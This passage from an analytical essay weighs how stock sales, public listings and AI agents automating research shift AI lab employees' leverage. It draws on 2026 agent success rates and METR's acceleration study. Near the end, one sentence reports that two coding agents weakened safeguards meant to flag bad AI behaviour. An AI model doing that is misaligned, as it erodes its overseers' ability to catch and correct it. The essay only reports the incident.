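In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees. This makes leaving easier because employees who sold stock have less to lose. The employee in the 2023 example had $2 million of units and a $400,000 offer from a rival, so she would leave only if she expected more than 80 percent of her colleagues to go. If she had already sold three quarters of her units, she would have $500,000 left to lose and would leave if she expected more than 20 percent of her colleagues to go. If she had sold everything, she could take the offer whatever she expected her colleagues to do.

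Selling shares also weakens the shared interest that united the staff in 2023. People who have already cashed out several million dollars can better afford to resign over a military contract, but they have less reason to join a campaign to rescue the company. Share sales therefore probably favour individual resignations on principle over mass action. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, left after the August sale to start something new, though he might well have left anyway.

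A stock market listing goes further. Anthropic completed the biggest listing ever in November 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and OpenAI was preparing for its own. Companies usually bar employees from selling for some months after a listing. After that, anyone can sell vested shares through a broker, and the company no longer decides who may take part in a sale. OpenAI used that power to keep former employees quiet until 2024, and would lose most of that power by going public.

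But a listing also lets staff see how a public quarrel affects the value of their stock. If the share price falls 4 percent, an employee with $5 million of stock loses $200,000 that day. That would discourage some people from signing letters. It would also worry managers, whose wealth is in the same stock and who would have to explain the fall to shareholders.

Labs can give employees a new financial reason to stay by granting stock that vests over several years, and they will presumably grant the most to the people they most fear losing. Among everyone else, a public listing should make leaving easier for long-serving employees than for recent recruits, who have little vested stock to sell. Long-serving employees also know the systems best, so on balance the ability to sell stock has probably increased the leverage of those who already had the most.

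### When agents do the research

Lovely argues that all this power is temporary. AI researchers are irreplaceable for now, but their job is to build systems that could replace them. If those systems fully automate AI research, labs will be able to replace their most expensive employees with chips, and researchers will lose their leverage before other workers do. In May Lovely doubted that this would happen in 2026. The organisers at DeepMind want union recognition quickly because they also see their leverage as temporary.

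According to OpenAI, in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

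These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed between March and October. Researchers might have learned which tasks agents do well, which would make the true improvement smaller than it looks, or they might have started giving agents harder tasks, which would make it larger.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 230 working days, that comes to about $550,000 and $5.3 million, so the heaviest users' agents would cost about as much as a standout researcher earned in early 2025. OpenAI surely pays less than list price to run its own models, but it is still now devoting resources to agents on a scale that labs used to reserve for people.

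Automation's effect on leverage depends on how much disruption departures would still cause. The ten engineers in the earlier example could win any demand costing less than $30 million, because replacing them would leave a training run idle for 120 days. AI agents that could look after much of the run and teach the replacements how it works might cut that gap to 20 days. The limit would then fall to $5 million, assuming management thought the engineers were as likely to leave as before.

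Agents are not very reliable yet. If an agent succeeds on 79 percent of its monitoring tasks and its failures are independent, it completes ten in a row only about 9 percent of the time. A lab that lost its engineers would still want people on call, especially since the tasks agents fail at may well be the unusual emergencies that do the most damage.

Each day of delay may also now lose a lab more progress than it once did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of how much AI speeds up a lab. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have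 been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If a lab now makes two days of progress in one, an interruption of the same length sets it back twice as far. Assuming each idle day does the lab twice as much harm, the engineers keep all their leverage as long as replacing them takes more than 60 days, half the previous threshold. If replacing them takes 20 days, they still lose most of it. Automation therefore weakens staff overall only if it shortens the time needed to replace them faster than it increases the harm from each idle day.

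### The people who direct the agents

Unlike Lovely, the Brookings commentary predicts that researchers' power will grow along with the power of the technology. This could happen if agents take over the routine work and make human judgement the scarce part.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause. The company has an interest in reassuring the public that people are in charge, but its usage data also support this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents were doing more at most stages of research by August but rarely did high-level planning. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts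 of training.

Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, explains how the remaining human work can become a bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant can at most double the project's speed, because the other half still takes as long as before. The people who do that other half then determine how fast the lab moves.

One survey result can support both sides. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question, and the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Taken literally, a team of six with agents is about as good as a team of ten without them. Four people have become dispensable, which is Lovely's point. But if one of the remaining six resigns, the team loses a sixth of its capacity, whereas losing one of ten would have cost it a tenth. (Respondents probably imagined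 losing their least useful colleagues, so this exaggerates how much agents could replace.)

Automation would then divide the staff further. OpenAI's agents have already taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and those teams had little leverage to begin with. People who choose research directions may gain leverage, at least for a while. So may people who can tell when an agent is wrong, because a lab that cannot fully trust its agents still needs employees to check them. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The same month, a sign error led it to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts based on an internal model's results.

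Researchers' advantage in judgement may not last long. OpenAI's staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, directing the agents may need only a few people whom executives can choose for their loyalty.

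The effect of losing a team's leader would be a better measure of whether automation weakens researchers' leverage than success rates on delegated tasks, which leave out the tasks that people keep for themselves. Labs forecast when projects will finish, so an evaluator with inside access could compare how far projects slipped after a leader left, in teams that relied heavily on agents and in teams that did not. If the delays are shrinking, staff are losing leverage.

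Pay would also be useful evidence. If directing agents is becoming more valuable, offers to senior researchers should keep rising even as labs hire fewer people to write code. If offers to both senior researchers and coders fall while the labs keep growing richer, Lovely is probably right. OpenAI has also proposed that labs publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. The share of research directions that agents choose would be a good one to include, since it would show whether choosing what to research, the last scarce skill, is still scarce.

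Employees who expect their leverage to fall have a reason to ask now for concessions that management could not easily take back. DeepMind's founders tried something similar when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Lovely recounts, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, that they turned down about twice as much money from Facebook because Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board in the contract. Google agreed to the board and to a ban on military use, but the board met only once, in 2015.
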